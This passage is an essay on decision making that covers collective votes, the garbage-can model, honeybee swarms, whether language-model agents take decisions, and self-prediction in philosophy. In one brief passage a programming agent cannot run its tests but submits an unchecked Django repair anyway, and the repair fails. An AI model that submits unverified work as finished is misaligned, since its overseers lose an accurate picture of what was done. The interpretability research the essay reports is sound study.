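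Bratman's conditions are hard for a large group to meet. The 470 residents who voted for the library did not know each other's plans, and some of those plans conflicted, so his account supports Bergstra's doubts. Gilbert's conditions are easier to meet, since she thinks large populations can commit themselves jointly if their members openly express their readiness to do so and all know this. But marking a secret ballot might express readiness to pursue a common goal, or only to accept the count. Accepting the count seems enough for a vote to settle what happens.

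### Choices that solve no problem

Intentions play very little part in the *garbage-can model*, which Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen proposed in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (1972). They had universities in mind, where goals are unclear, nobody quite understands what works, and people drift in and out of meetings. In the model, four streams flow through such an organisation more or less independently: problems, solutions, participants and occasions for making a choice. An occasion, such as a vacancy to fill, is like a bin into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they bring.

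"A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice" describes a computer simulation that ran for 20 periods, with 10 choices, 20 problems and 10 participants. In each period, participants and problems moved to the choice open to them that seemed closest to completion. The participants together brought 5.5 units of energy per period, of which 60 per cent was effective. Each problem needed 1.1 units when the organisation's load was light, 2.2 when it was moderate and 3.3 when it was heavy. The organisation made a choice once the effective energy spent on it covered the needs of the problems attached to it at that moment.

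Suppose a choice has two problems attached, each needing 2.2 units, and four participants with 0.55 units each. They contribute 4 × 0.55 × 0.6 = 1.32 effective units per period, so they need four periods to reach 4.4 and deal with both problems. Cohen and his colleagues called this *resolution*. In *flight*, both problems move to a more promising choice after, say, two periods, and the organisation immediately makes the first choice because it no longer has any problems attached. In *oversight*, the participants make a new choice quickly, before any problem attaches to it.

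Cohen and his colleagues simulated 81 kinds of organisation, which differed in their load, in how the participants' energy was distributed, and in which problems and people had access to which choices. They ran each kind with four orders of arrival, making 324 runs in total. Flight and oversight were common throughout. Resolution was the most common way of making a choice only when problems could not easily move elsewhere or, in some cases, when the load was light. Important choices were less likely than unimportant ones to solve problems.

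Bergstra thinks the model fits his theory. As he reads it, decision making produces plans that may solve future problems, and decision taking activates the right one at the right moment. But in the simulation, organisations make many choices without solving anything. His remarks about the polder fit the model better. He complained that unrelated issues, such as the euro crisis, had infected the search for a majority, and suggested giving the matter to an outside body. In the model's terms, that would keep other problems away from the choice. In the simulation, restricting access in this way made resolution more common.

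The simulation is weaker evidence about real organisations than its fame suggests. Jonathan Bendor, Terry Moe and Kenneth Shotts (2001) reran it for *Recycling the Garbage Can* and found that the simulated participants moved between choices in lockstep. That behaviour is far more orderly than in the verbal theory, where people and problems meet largely by accident. The distinction between resolution, flight and oversight is still useful despite this criticism, because researchers can look for each in the minutes of a real committee.

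### How a swarm of bees finds a home

Honeybees act as a group without making a formal decision. In late spring, a queen and some ten thousand workers may leave a crowded hive and hang from a branch while a few hundred scouts search for a hollow tree. A scout that finds a good cavity returns and performs a waggle dance, whose angle and length indicate where the cavity is. Other scouts follow the dance, inspect the site and may dance for it too.

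Scouts dance longer for better sites, but Thomas Seeley (2003), in *Consensus building during nest-site selection in honey bee swarms*, found that a scout performs about 15 fewer circuits of the dance each time she returns. This decline magnifies differences in quality. Suppose one scout starts with 90 circuits and another with 45. The first will perform 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315 in all, and the second 45 + 30 + 15 = 90, so a site that seemed twice as good gets three and a half times as much dancing. Seeley and Susannah Buhrman (2001) offered swarms one good nest box and four mediocre ones, and four out of five swarms settled on the good one.

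A swarm could deadlock between two equally good sites. In *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2012) set out two identical boxes and marked the scouts at each with a different colour. Dancers received "stop signals", each a head-butt with a short beep, mostly from scouts that had visited the other box. The more signals a dancer received, the sooner she tended to stop dancing.

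Their mathematical model shows why this helps. Let A and B be the shares of scouts committed to each site, and U the share that is uncommitted. For equally good sites,

dA/dt = γ·U + ρ·A·U − α·A − σ·A·B

where γ is the rate at which scouts find the site for themselves, ρ the rate of recruitment, α the rate of giving up and σ the strength of the stop signals. The equation for B is the same with A and B exchanged. Subtracting one from the other gives

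d(A − B)/dt = (ρ·U − α) · (A − B)

so a small lead grows only if ρ·U is larger than α, which requires enough uncommitted scouts. Take γ = α = 0.1 and ρ = 1, again as invented values. Without stop signals, an evenly divided swarm has only about 8 per cent of its scouts uncommitted, which is below the 10 per cent needed, and any lead dies away. With σ = 3, about 54 per cent are uncommitted, and the site that is slightly ahead recruits more of them.

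The bees start preparing to leave before all the scouts agree on a site. When about 20 to 30 scouts are at one site at the same time, they return to the swarm and make a high-pitched piping sound, which prompts the other bees to warm up their flight muscles. Seeley and Visscher (2004) tested the importance of this quorum in *Quorum sensing during nest-site selection by honeybee swarms* by putting five good boxes side by side in place of one. As many scouts came as before, but they spread out over the boxes, so it took longer for enough of them to gather at any single one. The scouts started piping much later than they did with one box, and the swarm also left much later.

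### Is reaching a quorum a decision?

This experiment is good evidence that the quorum is a real event with effects, so someone who dates the outcome to that moment isn't merely postulating a decision. But the event is not decision taking in Bergstra's sense, because no scout acts in a recognised role and the gathering leaves no lasting record of what the others should do. The piping is a passing signal, more like a shouted command than a written one.

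Whether the swarm makes a choice depends on whether it is an agent with a menu of options. By the time the quorum forms, the scouts have often advertised several sites, and the swarm flies to one of them. But most scouts have visited only one site, so the menu exists only in their combined dances, and it changes as they discover new cavities. List and Pettit's approach makes it easier to accept a menu that no individual member has. If the scouts find only one suitable cavity, the swarm has no alternatives to choose from, but the scouts still need a quorum before it leaves. That case is closer to action determination than to choice.

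The quorum triggers the swarm's departure, but it is neither a decision nor a choice. On Bergstra's account, a choice isn't complete until the agent performs the selected option. The German zoologist Martin Lindauer, who studied swarms in the 1950s, saw one take off while its scouts were still divided between two sites. It had only one queen and couldn't go to both, so it had to settle again and resume the search.

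## Do software agents take decisions?

Unlike a swarm of bees, a computer program could easily leave a written order for anyone to follow. Bergstra nevertheless argued in 2012 that software agents choose without deciding, for two reasons. First, an agent that takes decisions must explicitly track its intentions and expectations, and it and others must act by consulting a stock of recorded outcomes. Designers can build software this way, but software can behave intelligently without it. Second, the agent needs a role that gives its outcomes weight with others, and Bergstra found it hard to imagine software in such a role unless it impersonated a person who held one.

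He concluded that decision taking is an advanced but achievable feature for software. New kinds of software could therefore make his claim outdated without affecting his definition.

Bergstra also held that control of a software agent has to be described at several levels. The table applies his six levels to an invented example, in which Leila, a bicycle shop owner, uses a software agent to reorder stock.

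| Level of control | In Leila's shop |
|---|---|
| Hardware controls that the software can't reach | The computer slows down when it overheats |
| Simple algorithms | A rule reorders inner tubes when fewer than ten are left |
| Explicit reasoning | The agent works out whether a cheaper supplier would deliver in time |
| Recorded information that later actions depend on | The agent writes a restocking plan, and orders follow from it |
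| Social choice among several agents | Three agents vote on which supplier to use |
| Human engineers | An engineer decides which version of the software the shop will run |

Bergstra uses the term "artificial decision taking" only at the level of recorded information. If Leila says that the software decided to order inner tubes, she may just mean that the rule applied.

### From tokens to tool calls

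Many agents now run on large language models, which produce text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a score zᵢ for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The temperature, T, is a setting. A separate routine draws one token using these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process starts again. If there were only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the first would have a probability of 0.73 at T = 1 and 0.88 at T = 0.5. As T approaches 0, the program always takes the token with the highest score.

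Each draw seems to fit the definition of a choice, since the program selects one token from a fixed vocabulary and writes it. But most draws have a nearly certain result. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) measured uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 when one token is certain and about 0.69 when two are equally likely. In a sample of a million tokens, 80 per cent had an entropy below 0.672. Low-entropy tokens were often word endings or fragments of code. The paper calls the uncertain minority "forking tokens" because they often lead to different lines of reasoning.

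Even when a model is uncertain which token to write, the choice may have little effect. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) points out that "company" and "company's" may both be likely although it hardly matters which one the model writes. It proposes substituting one token for another and letting the model continue, to see whether the result changes. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that fewer than a tenth of the most uncertain 30 per cent of tokens were involved in planning.

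A *tool call* is a better candidate for a choice. Developers give an agent a list of tools, such as a search engine or a payment service, and the agent uses one by writing its name and some details in a fixed format. The agent picks the tool from this list, but it usually has no list of details to pick from. Leila's agent can pick "place order", but it has to compose the order itself, which is closer to action determination.

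Agents often write out some reasoning before they call a tool, but the reasoning may not settle whether they call it. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict whether two small models would call a tool. Given one request that led to a call and one that did not, the probe could tell them apart more than 90 per cent of the time before the model had written any reasoning.

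The researchers then altered the internal activity to make a call more or less likely. Depending on the model and the test, this reversed the behaviour in 7 to 79 per cent of cases. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool was a volume control. The model originally replied that it couldn't play music. After the alteration, it produced a chain of reasoning that ended with setting the volume to 100.

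The reasoning may still matter despite these results. The probe's early reading matched its reading at the end of the reasoning in just over 80 per cent of cases, so the reasoning may have changed the answer in some of the others. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) also found that answers were mostly much harder to read in advance in GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason, than in models without that training. It suggests that such a model largely works out its answer while it reasons.

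Researchers can also often predict and change *which* tool a model will call. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports switching the call from one tool to another for 56 to 78 per cent of the pairs tested, across eight models. When a request was about equally close to two tools, the model was more likely to call the wrong one. On Bergstra's account, the agent has not chosen until it makes the call, even if something determined much earlier which tool it would call.

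### Rhymes settled before the line begins

A model that writes one token at a time could still settle some of its later words in advance. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The model took the most likely token at each step and produced "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

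The researchers found *features*, patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular concepts, for both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had begun the second line. This suggests that the model did not simply produce the line word by word and find a rhyme only at the end. The monkeys similarly seemed to prepare two reaches at once. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "habit" much more often, and the words leading up to it changed as well.

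The researchers also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" while the model was completing 25 other poems, and the line ended with the inserted word in 70 per cent of cases. In the carrot couplet, such changes worked only at the line break. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed some planned words, or the model may not always plan.

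In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) repeated the study on the larger Claude Opus 4.6. They trained one copy of the model to describe its internal activity in words and another to turn the words back into activity. The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese, then used the edited description to alter the model's activity. This worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

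It is less clear to what extent smaller, openly available models plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that planning requires an internal representation that causes a later word and also shapes the words before it. Being able to predict the later word from the model's activity is not enough, since one can also predict the output of a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which does not plan. For example, the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" must continue with "an" if the word after that is "accountant". In Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, suppressing the features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, though only the largest model reliably got the article right.

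Couplets gave a weaker result. Hanna and Ameisen could often make the larger models use a different rhyme, but the words before it did not fit the new rhyme any better than the original words had. Maar, Paperno and colleagues were more positive in *What's the plan?* (2026), which tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second line, then had the model fill in the missing word. It supplied the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line must have been leading towards it. This test is easier to pass, because the line only has to favour its rhyme slightly.

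Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found a further reason for caution. They replaced a model's internal activity at the line break with activity from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time. In the largest Qwen and Llama models they tested, it had almost no effect, although a probe could detect the coming rhyme at the line break. Those models kept relying on the last word of the first line instead of the rhyme information stored at the line break.

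The same problem arises over longer stretches of text. For *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four models write 2,000 stories and classified the main events by whether they changed a character, a relationship or the world of the story. Probes predicted the types of at least the next four events better than a guess based on how common each type was, but they beat predictions from the text alone only for the next event. Beyond that, the probes may have been picking up what a careful reader could infer from the story so far.

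Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with model size, so these experiments probably underestimate what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. The experiments establish that some models settle on a word before they write it. Like an intention, this state guides what comes next, but none of the experiments identifies a moment when the model formed it through a mental decision.

### Is every token a decision?

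One could still argue that a language model decides at every step, because it can't continue without a new token. The argument is stronger than it was for the modelled driver, because a 1,000-token answer involves 1,000 separate selections inside the program itself.

This is true of the mechanism, but it doesn't follow that the agent decided 1,000 times. The number of selections depends partly on how the developers divided words into tokens. If "accountant" takes two tokens instead of one, the program makes an extra selection, but the agent doesn't do anything more. In the carrot couplet, the program selected "like" in the same way as "rabbit", but partly because the features for "rabbit" were already active.

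Occasionally a single draw settles something important. Suppose Leila's agent has finished its reasoning, and the next token will be "order" with probability 0.6 or "wait" with probability 0.4. The draw determines whether the shop gets its tyres. This is like noise carrying an accumulator over its threshold, and it is reasonable to call the result a choice because ordering and waiting, unlike "company" and "company's", are both options in the agent's task. Finding out where an agent chooses requires finding out which substitutions would change what it does. Even then, a draw is not decision taking in Bergstra's sense, since nobody acts on the token "order" until the agent has sent an order.

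### Plans that other agents carry out

Bergstra's first reason, about explicit records, applies less well to these agents than to earlier software. According to *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, agents store, update and discard information in scratchpads and to-do lists. Some also write for each other. In one system for optimising hardware designs, an "insertion agent" carries out a plan it has been given. In another, a separate check stops the lead agent from moving on when a task only appears finished.

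A plan that one agent sends to another is better evidence of a decision than a note an agent writes to itself. An agent might have acted the same way without its note, just as a car would still brake if it kept no log. But if the second agent knows only what is in the plan, it must be acting on the plan. One could test this by changing the plan before the second agent receives it and seeing whether that agent's behaviour changes.

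These examples come from research systems, so they show that software can work this way but not how common it is. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* reports that in 100 recorded runs of a system that solved mathematics problems, only 2.8 per cent of the labels were for "deciding", and that the share was lower in two programming systems. But the paper labels planning separately, so these figures are a poor guide to how often agents produce decision outcomes.

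A lasting outcome is also not enough. In one run, a programming agent was repairing a fault in Django, a web framework. It wrote that it should test the repair but couldn't run the necessary server. It submitted the repair anyway, and the repair failed. The agent had produced something for others to act on, but Bergstra also requires grounds for expecting the outcome to achieve what the decider intends. The paper found the same pattern in 4 of 16 unsuccessful runs and 1 of 16 successful ones.

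It is harder to say whether such an agent has intentions and expectations. It can certainly state them, which meets the part of Bergstra's definition about what a decider tells others. But the "Baby Shark" example is a reason not to treat such statements as a reliable account of what produced the behaviour.

### Borrowed authority

Bergstra's second reason was that software lacks a role with authority. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* separates what an agent can do from what it is authorised to do. Leila's agent may be able to empty the shop's bank account, but she has authorised it only to buy stock. The paper argues that in most deployments an agent's authority ultimately comes from a *principal*, the person or organisation it acts for.

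People can take decisions with authority that someone else gave them. If Leila employs a clerk to buy tyres, his authority comes from her too, but he can still take a decision in Bergstra's sense by signing an order. If suppliers know that the agent is software and accept its orders as they would accept the clerk's, Bergstra's second reason no longer excludes it. The case is different if the agent writes under Leila's name and the supplier thinks she wrote the message, because Bergstra already made an exception for impersonation.

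However, a supplier may send the tyres only because the order came from the shop's account, as it would if a simple reordering rule had placed the order. In that case, the supplier recognises the shop's authority but gives the agent no role of its own. The case for the agent having a role is stronger if it can negotiate a discount and the supplier treats the agent's written acceptance as final.

Suppose Leila's agent orders 40 tyres on those terms. The parts of the strict definition then come from different places:

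| Part of the definition | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|
| Lasting outcome | The agent, which writes the order |
| Stated intention and expectation | The agent's text, although the aim of keeping the shop stocked is Leila's |
| Role | Leila, who can withdraw it |
| Protocol | The developers, whose program checks each order against a budget |
| Carrying out the order | The supplier |

The developers may also set how long the agent keeps to a plan before reconsidering it, which *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) treats as a design choice.

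An agent of this kind meets enough of the definition that it is no longer safe to say, in general, that software agents choose without deciding. That is still true of the simple reordering rule and of most of what the agent does between orders. Cases where one agent passes work to another are less clear. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* calls it an open problem how authority, budgets and accountability should carry over, and who is responsible if the second agent fails.

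Leila can also change who takes the decision without changing the software's reasoning. If she has to approve each order, the agent's text is only a draft, and she takes the decision by approving it. If she turns approval off, the agent can send the same text straight to the supplier, and there is then a much stronger case that the agent took the decision itself.

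## How far can behaviour be predicted when decisions are rare?

A supplier who receives a signed order for 40 tyres knows what the shop expects next. Most behaviour comes with no such document, so forecasting it requires other evidence, but that does not always make it harder to forecast. People may know to within five minutes when their neighbour will walk the dog tomorrow, even though the neighbour has never decided on a time.

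### Predicting someone who follows a habit

Bergstra uses the term "choice determination" for the factors that may let an outsider predict a selection. For a driver on her way to work, these might include the roads she knows, her dislike of queues and the route she took yesterday. None of these is a decision, and an observer can rely on them without assuming that she made one.

When an agent has no set list of options to choose from, the observer must also predict what will occur to her. Someone who knew what the fire commander on the overpass needed might well have predicted that he would use a rope, but he never thought of it.

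Habit is often the most useful of these factors. Suppose Petra drives to work by her usual route unless something makes her reconsider, which happens on 5 per cent of days. When she reconsiders, she keeps to the usual route half the time. The probability that she takes it on any given day is

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975

A colleague who predicts every morning that Petra will take her usual route will be right on 39 days out of 40. If the days are independent, the probability that she takes it 20 days in a row is 0.975²⁰, or about 0.60. He can therefore be nearly certain of each daily forecast but much less sure that she will keep to the route for a whole month. All the uncertainty comes from the days when Petra reconsiders. If she reconsidered every morning, he could do no better than toss a coin.

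The forecast for the month fails if her occasions for reconsidering cluster. Suppose roadworks disrupt one working week in 20, chosen at random. Petra reconsiders every morning of a disrupted week and never in other weeks, so she still reconsiders on 5 per cent of days. The probability of an unbroken week is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.95, and the colleague's figures change as follows:

| Probability that Petra takes the usual route | Scattered days | Disrupted weeks |
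|---|---|---|
| On any given day | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| On all 20 days of four weeks | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| On Tuesday, if she took another route on Monday | 0.975 | 0.50 |

If he wrongly assumes scattered days, he will be too pessimistic about the month and far too confident after the first break.

Clustering matters even more for forecasting the behaviour of many people. If 1,000 drivers like Petra reconsider independently, about 25 of them leave the usual route each day, and on most days the number is between 15 and 35. If they all reconsider on the same mornings, because a bridge is closed for example, nobody leaves the usual route on 95 per cent of days and about 500 do on the rest. The average is still 25 a day, but the number on any given day is never close to that.

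A long record can mislead when people start reconsidering the decision behind it. The Hedwige polder had stayed dry for a century, but once politicians kept revisiting whether to flood it, Bergstra thought its fate was probably difficult for everyone involved to predict.

The calculation for Petra also depends on her returning to her usual route after each break from it. If she stays with any new route she tries, the probability that she is still using the old one on the twentieth day is only 0.60. Her colleague can improve his forecasts by finding out what makes her reconsider. If it is always a traffic report, he can listen to the radio too, and he will be unsure only on days when he hears of a jam.

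Telling an agent what she is forecast to do may make the forecast wrong. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) argues that even an observer with full information about a free agent can't always predict what she will do, although she does not choose at random. Suppose Petra reads her colleague's forecast each morning and always does the opposite. Any forecast he shows her will be wrong, however well he knows her. He can still predict her correctly if he keeps the forecast to himself.

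### Predicting an act while deliberating about it

The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi think a person should not predict her own choice while she is deliberating about it. Levi's slogan is "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* distinguishes two versions of this thesis. On the weak version, a deliberating agent can't be certain which option she will choose. On the strong version, which Spohn and Levi defend, she can't assign any probabilities to her options, not even 0.5 each. Other people may still assign probabilities to what she will do.

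Spohn's argument relies on a common way of measuring probabilities by bets. If Petra would either buy or sell, for 45 cents, a bet that pays 1 euro if it rains, her probability of rain is 0.45. Now suppose she is choosing between the main road and a side road, and the side road is worth 4 euros more to her. Somebody offers her a bet that she will take the main road:

| Price of the bet | Prize | Net gain if she wins | What she does |
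|---|---|---|---|
| 10 euros | 15 euros | 5 euros | Buys the bet and takes the main road, which leaves her 1 euro better off |
| 4 euros | 6 euros | 2 euros | Refuses the bet and takes the side road |

Both bets cost two thirds of the prize. If Petra were betting on rain, she would find both attractive or neither, depending on whether she thought the probability of rain was above two thirds. Here she accepts one and refuses the other, because she can make sure she wins and only the net gain matters. Spohn concluded that bets reveal no probability for her own act.

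Levi (2007) argues in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that if betting rates measure probability, an agent is certain that she will take the option she prefers. If Petra prefers the side road, she would pay anything up to 1 euro for a bet that pays 1 euro if she takes it, since she can buy the bet and then take that road. But Levi also holds that an option is not open to her if she is certain that she won't take it. Only the best option would then be left, and the principles of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. Levi concludes that probabilities for one's own options are useless to someone deliberating, because she can't use them to calculate expected values, though he does not say that assigning them is inconsistent.

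Rabinowicz objects that betting on an act differs from deciding to do it. Petra might buy the bet and then fail to take the road, so she has reason to be wary of a bet with no net gain. He compares her to a motorist behind a slow vehicle, who is willing to swerve and accelerate but won't accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. Levi replies that buying the bet and taking the road together form a single option under her control, so she has no reason to doubt that she will take the road if she buys the bet.

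Rabinowicz concedes that ordinary bets can't measure these probabilities, because the offer of a bet changes what the agent is likely to do, but he blames the method of measurement. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, supports him with an example that involves no deliberation. Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would lie awake worrying. It would be odd to infer that he assigns no probability to falling asleep.

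Rabinowicz also describes a bet that would not influence what the person does. Petra commits herself to a bet that she will take the main road, with a price of 60 and a prize of 100, without knowing whether she will have to buy or sell it. If her probability of taking the main road is P, buying is worth 100P − 60 to her and selling is worth 60 − 100P. If she guards against the worse of the two, she will accept only when neither value is negative, which requires P to be 0.6. The bet gives her no motive to take either road, since she doesn't know which would pay. He admits that people seldom know so little about what a bet will require of them.

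The thesis also seems to require people to ignore what they know. Petra remembers that she has kept to the usual route half the times she has reconsidered, and an outsider with that record would give a probability of 0.5 to her keeping to it again. Hájek sees no reason why she should have less evidence than the outsider. New evidence may also arrive during deliberation. If someone is choosing between two universities and one raises its offer by 10,000 dollars, the probability she gives to going there should rise before she decides. Hájek adds, against Levi, that a rational person need not be certain of choosing rationally, and may not yet have worked out which option is best.

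The philosopher James Joyce also rejects the thesis. According to Hájek, Joyce holds that a person's own volition provides evidence that outweighs any evidence outsiders have. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* argues that such disagreements are often about words. The thesis holds if a probability has to play its usual part in guiding bets, but it fails under a trivial extension of that model.

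Even if Petra can have these probabilities, she may not need them. Rabinowicz suggests that they could save her time by letting her give less thought to options she is unlikely to choose. This is useful but risky, because she may not notice that an option has become the best if she skips it for having always rejected it before.

### Acts that nobody is deliberating about

In *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, Spohn applies his principle only to acts "presently at issue". Once Petra has judged the side road to be best, she can easily predict that she will take it, but the prediction follows from her judgement and can't contribute to it. This reason doesn't apply to next Tuesday's drive, because she isn't evaluating it now. Spohn accepts that people can predict their later intentional acts, and he counts habitual acts among these because he thinks most habits are under rational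 control. In his view, such a prediction depends on predicting the situation in which the person will act, so if Petra is unsure which road she will take on Tuesday, she is also unsure what she will then know and want.

If most acts are habitual, the thesis rules out very little self-prediction. In the example, Petra thinks about her route on about one day in 20, perhaps for a minute. The rest of the time she can use the figure of 0.975 just as her colleague does. Bergstra's claim that decisions are scarce is not enough to show this, because the amount of self-prediction ruled out depends on how often people deliberate, and a person could deliberate all day without producing a decision outcome.

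Rabinowicz points out that the prohibition, if it holds, also covers every event whose probability depends on what the agent does now. Hájek imagines choosing between pizza and Chinese food on a Tuesday when he believes that he will choose the same way next Tuesday. On Spohn and Levi's view, he can then have no probability for next week's dinner either. Similarly, if Petra is considering whether to change her route for good, she loses her forecast for the whole month. The absent-minded driver can't even tell the act he is deliberating about from the one at the other junction.

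### Professor Procrastinate

Sometimes what a person should do now depends on what he will do later. In 1986 Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described Professor Procrastinate, whom an editor has invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job and able to do it, but he knows that if he accepts he will keep putting it off.

Suppose a review by the professor is worth 100, a review by somebody else 60, and no review 0. If he would write the review with probability p after accepting, then accepting is worth 100p, so he should accept only if p is above 0.6. His record suggests that p is about 0.1, which makes accepting worth 10, so on this reasoning he should decline. He treats his later conduct as a fact to plan around, as the house buyer does when she takes the train because she knows she never listens to the radio. Levi's version of the thesis permits this because writing the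 review is not yet an option for the professor when he answers the editor, so he can assign it a probability as he would to someone else's act.

The opposing answer is that the professor should accept and resolve to write the review. Nothing will stop him from writing except himself, and if he treats his own delays as outside his control, he seems to be making an excuse. In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) discusses a related view defended by Berislav Marušić. Marušić thinks a person should use evidence of his own weakness to judge how difficult a task will be and plan for that difficulty, but not to predict that he will fail. Hieronymi replies that difficulty may not be the problem, since writing the review could be the easiest option if the professor could count on himself to do it.

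Hieronymi also rejects the assumption that an act can't be both predictable and up to the agent. That assumption makes the two answers look further apart than they are. A person with a genetic condition may have a 30 per cent chance of a fatal illness. Whether she gets it is uncertain, but no decision of hers can affect it. A woman who hasn't decided whether to adopt a child may be certain that she will, because her best friend has assured her of it and she trusts her friend. Whether she adopts still depends on her decision. If Hieronymi is right, even the weak version of Levi's thesis is false, and the professor can expect not to write while accepting that he could.

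Hieronymi thinks he should decline, because relying on his resolve would be irresponsible when other people bear the risk. He would do better still to find a way to make himself write, such as a side bet that raises the stakes. If that increased p from 0.1 to 0.7, accepting would be worth 70, leaving aside what he might lose on the bet.

But planning around one's own failings can also be an excuse. Stephen White, who defends a limited use of such predictions in *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020), imagines Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets and tells a friend's secret today to impress a popular crowd, on the grounds that he would let it out sooner or later. In a variant, Pierre tells it where it will do little harm, because otherwise he would probably reveal it when it could do much more. Hieronymi and White both think telling the secret is acceptable in the variant but not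 in the original case. White's rule is that people may not use their expected wrongdoing to gain benefits that a better person would have to forgo. By this rule, the professor may decline so that somebody else writes the review, but he must not accept, keep the free book and skip the work on the grounds that he would never have finished it.

It is better for him to decline the invitation, but that doesn't help if he has already accepted. On the day of the deadline, he has to decide whether to write now, rather than forecast whether he will write later, and a prediction can't replace that decision. If he pretends that his record has already settled whether he will write, he is guilty of what Jean-Paul Sartre called bad faith.

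### What a promise adds

Suppose the professor accepts and promises the editor a review by 1 June. According to Bergstra, a promise starts five reasoning processes in each person who receives it, and these run at the same time and affect one another. The table applies them to the editor, with invented details.

| What she reasons about | Her conclusion |
|---|---|
| What to expect | The review will arrive by 1 June |
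| How to tell whether he is keeping the promise | A draft by the middle of May would be a good sign |
| Whether he is keeping it | He has sent nothing by 20 May |
| How far to trust him | Less than before |
| What to do next | Ask another reviewer to stand by |

A promise can make behaviour more predictable in two ways. It tells the people who receive it what the promiser intends, which they might not be able to infer from his habits. It may also give him a reason to do as he said, because he knows they will check and will trust him less if he fails. A promise is often meant to alter the act in question, even though this same effect made Spohn's bets useless as a measure.

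The editor's assessment also improves her later forecasts. Suppose she thinks a new reviewer is equally likely to be reliable, keeping 90 per cent of promises, or unreliable, keeping 30 per cent. She will put the probability that he keeps his first promise at 0.60. If he keeps it, she should raise her probability for the next one to 0.75, and if he breaks it, she should lower it to about 0.38. Whether Professor Procrastinate keeps a promise will change her expectations of him very little, because she already knows his record well.

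Other people can build plans on a promise, much as Bratman's planner builds on her own intentions, without knowing whether the promiser will decide anything when the time comes. If Petra promises a colleague a lift every morning, she may stop thinking about her route. If she now reconsiders it on only 1 per cent of days, and still takes the usual route on half of those, the probability that she takes it 20 days in a row rises from 0.60 to 0.90.

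The effect of a promise may not last. Bergstra treats the outcome of a promise as a set of copies, one for each person who received it, and expects people to forget or distort their copies at different speeds. By March, Petra's colleague may still be waiting at the corner for a lift, while Petra thinks she offered him lifts only for the winter.
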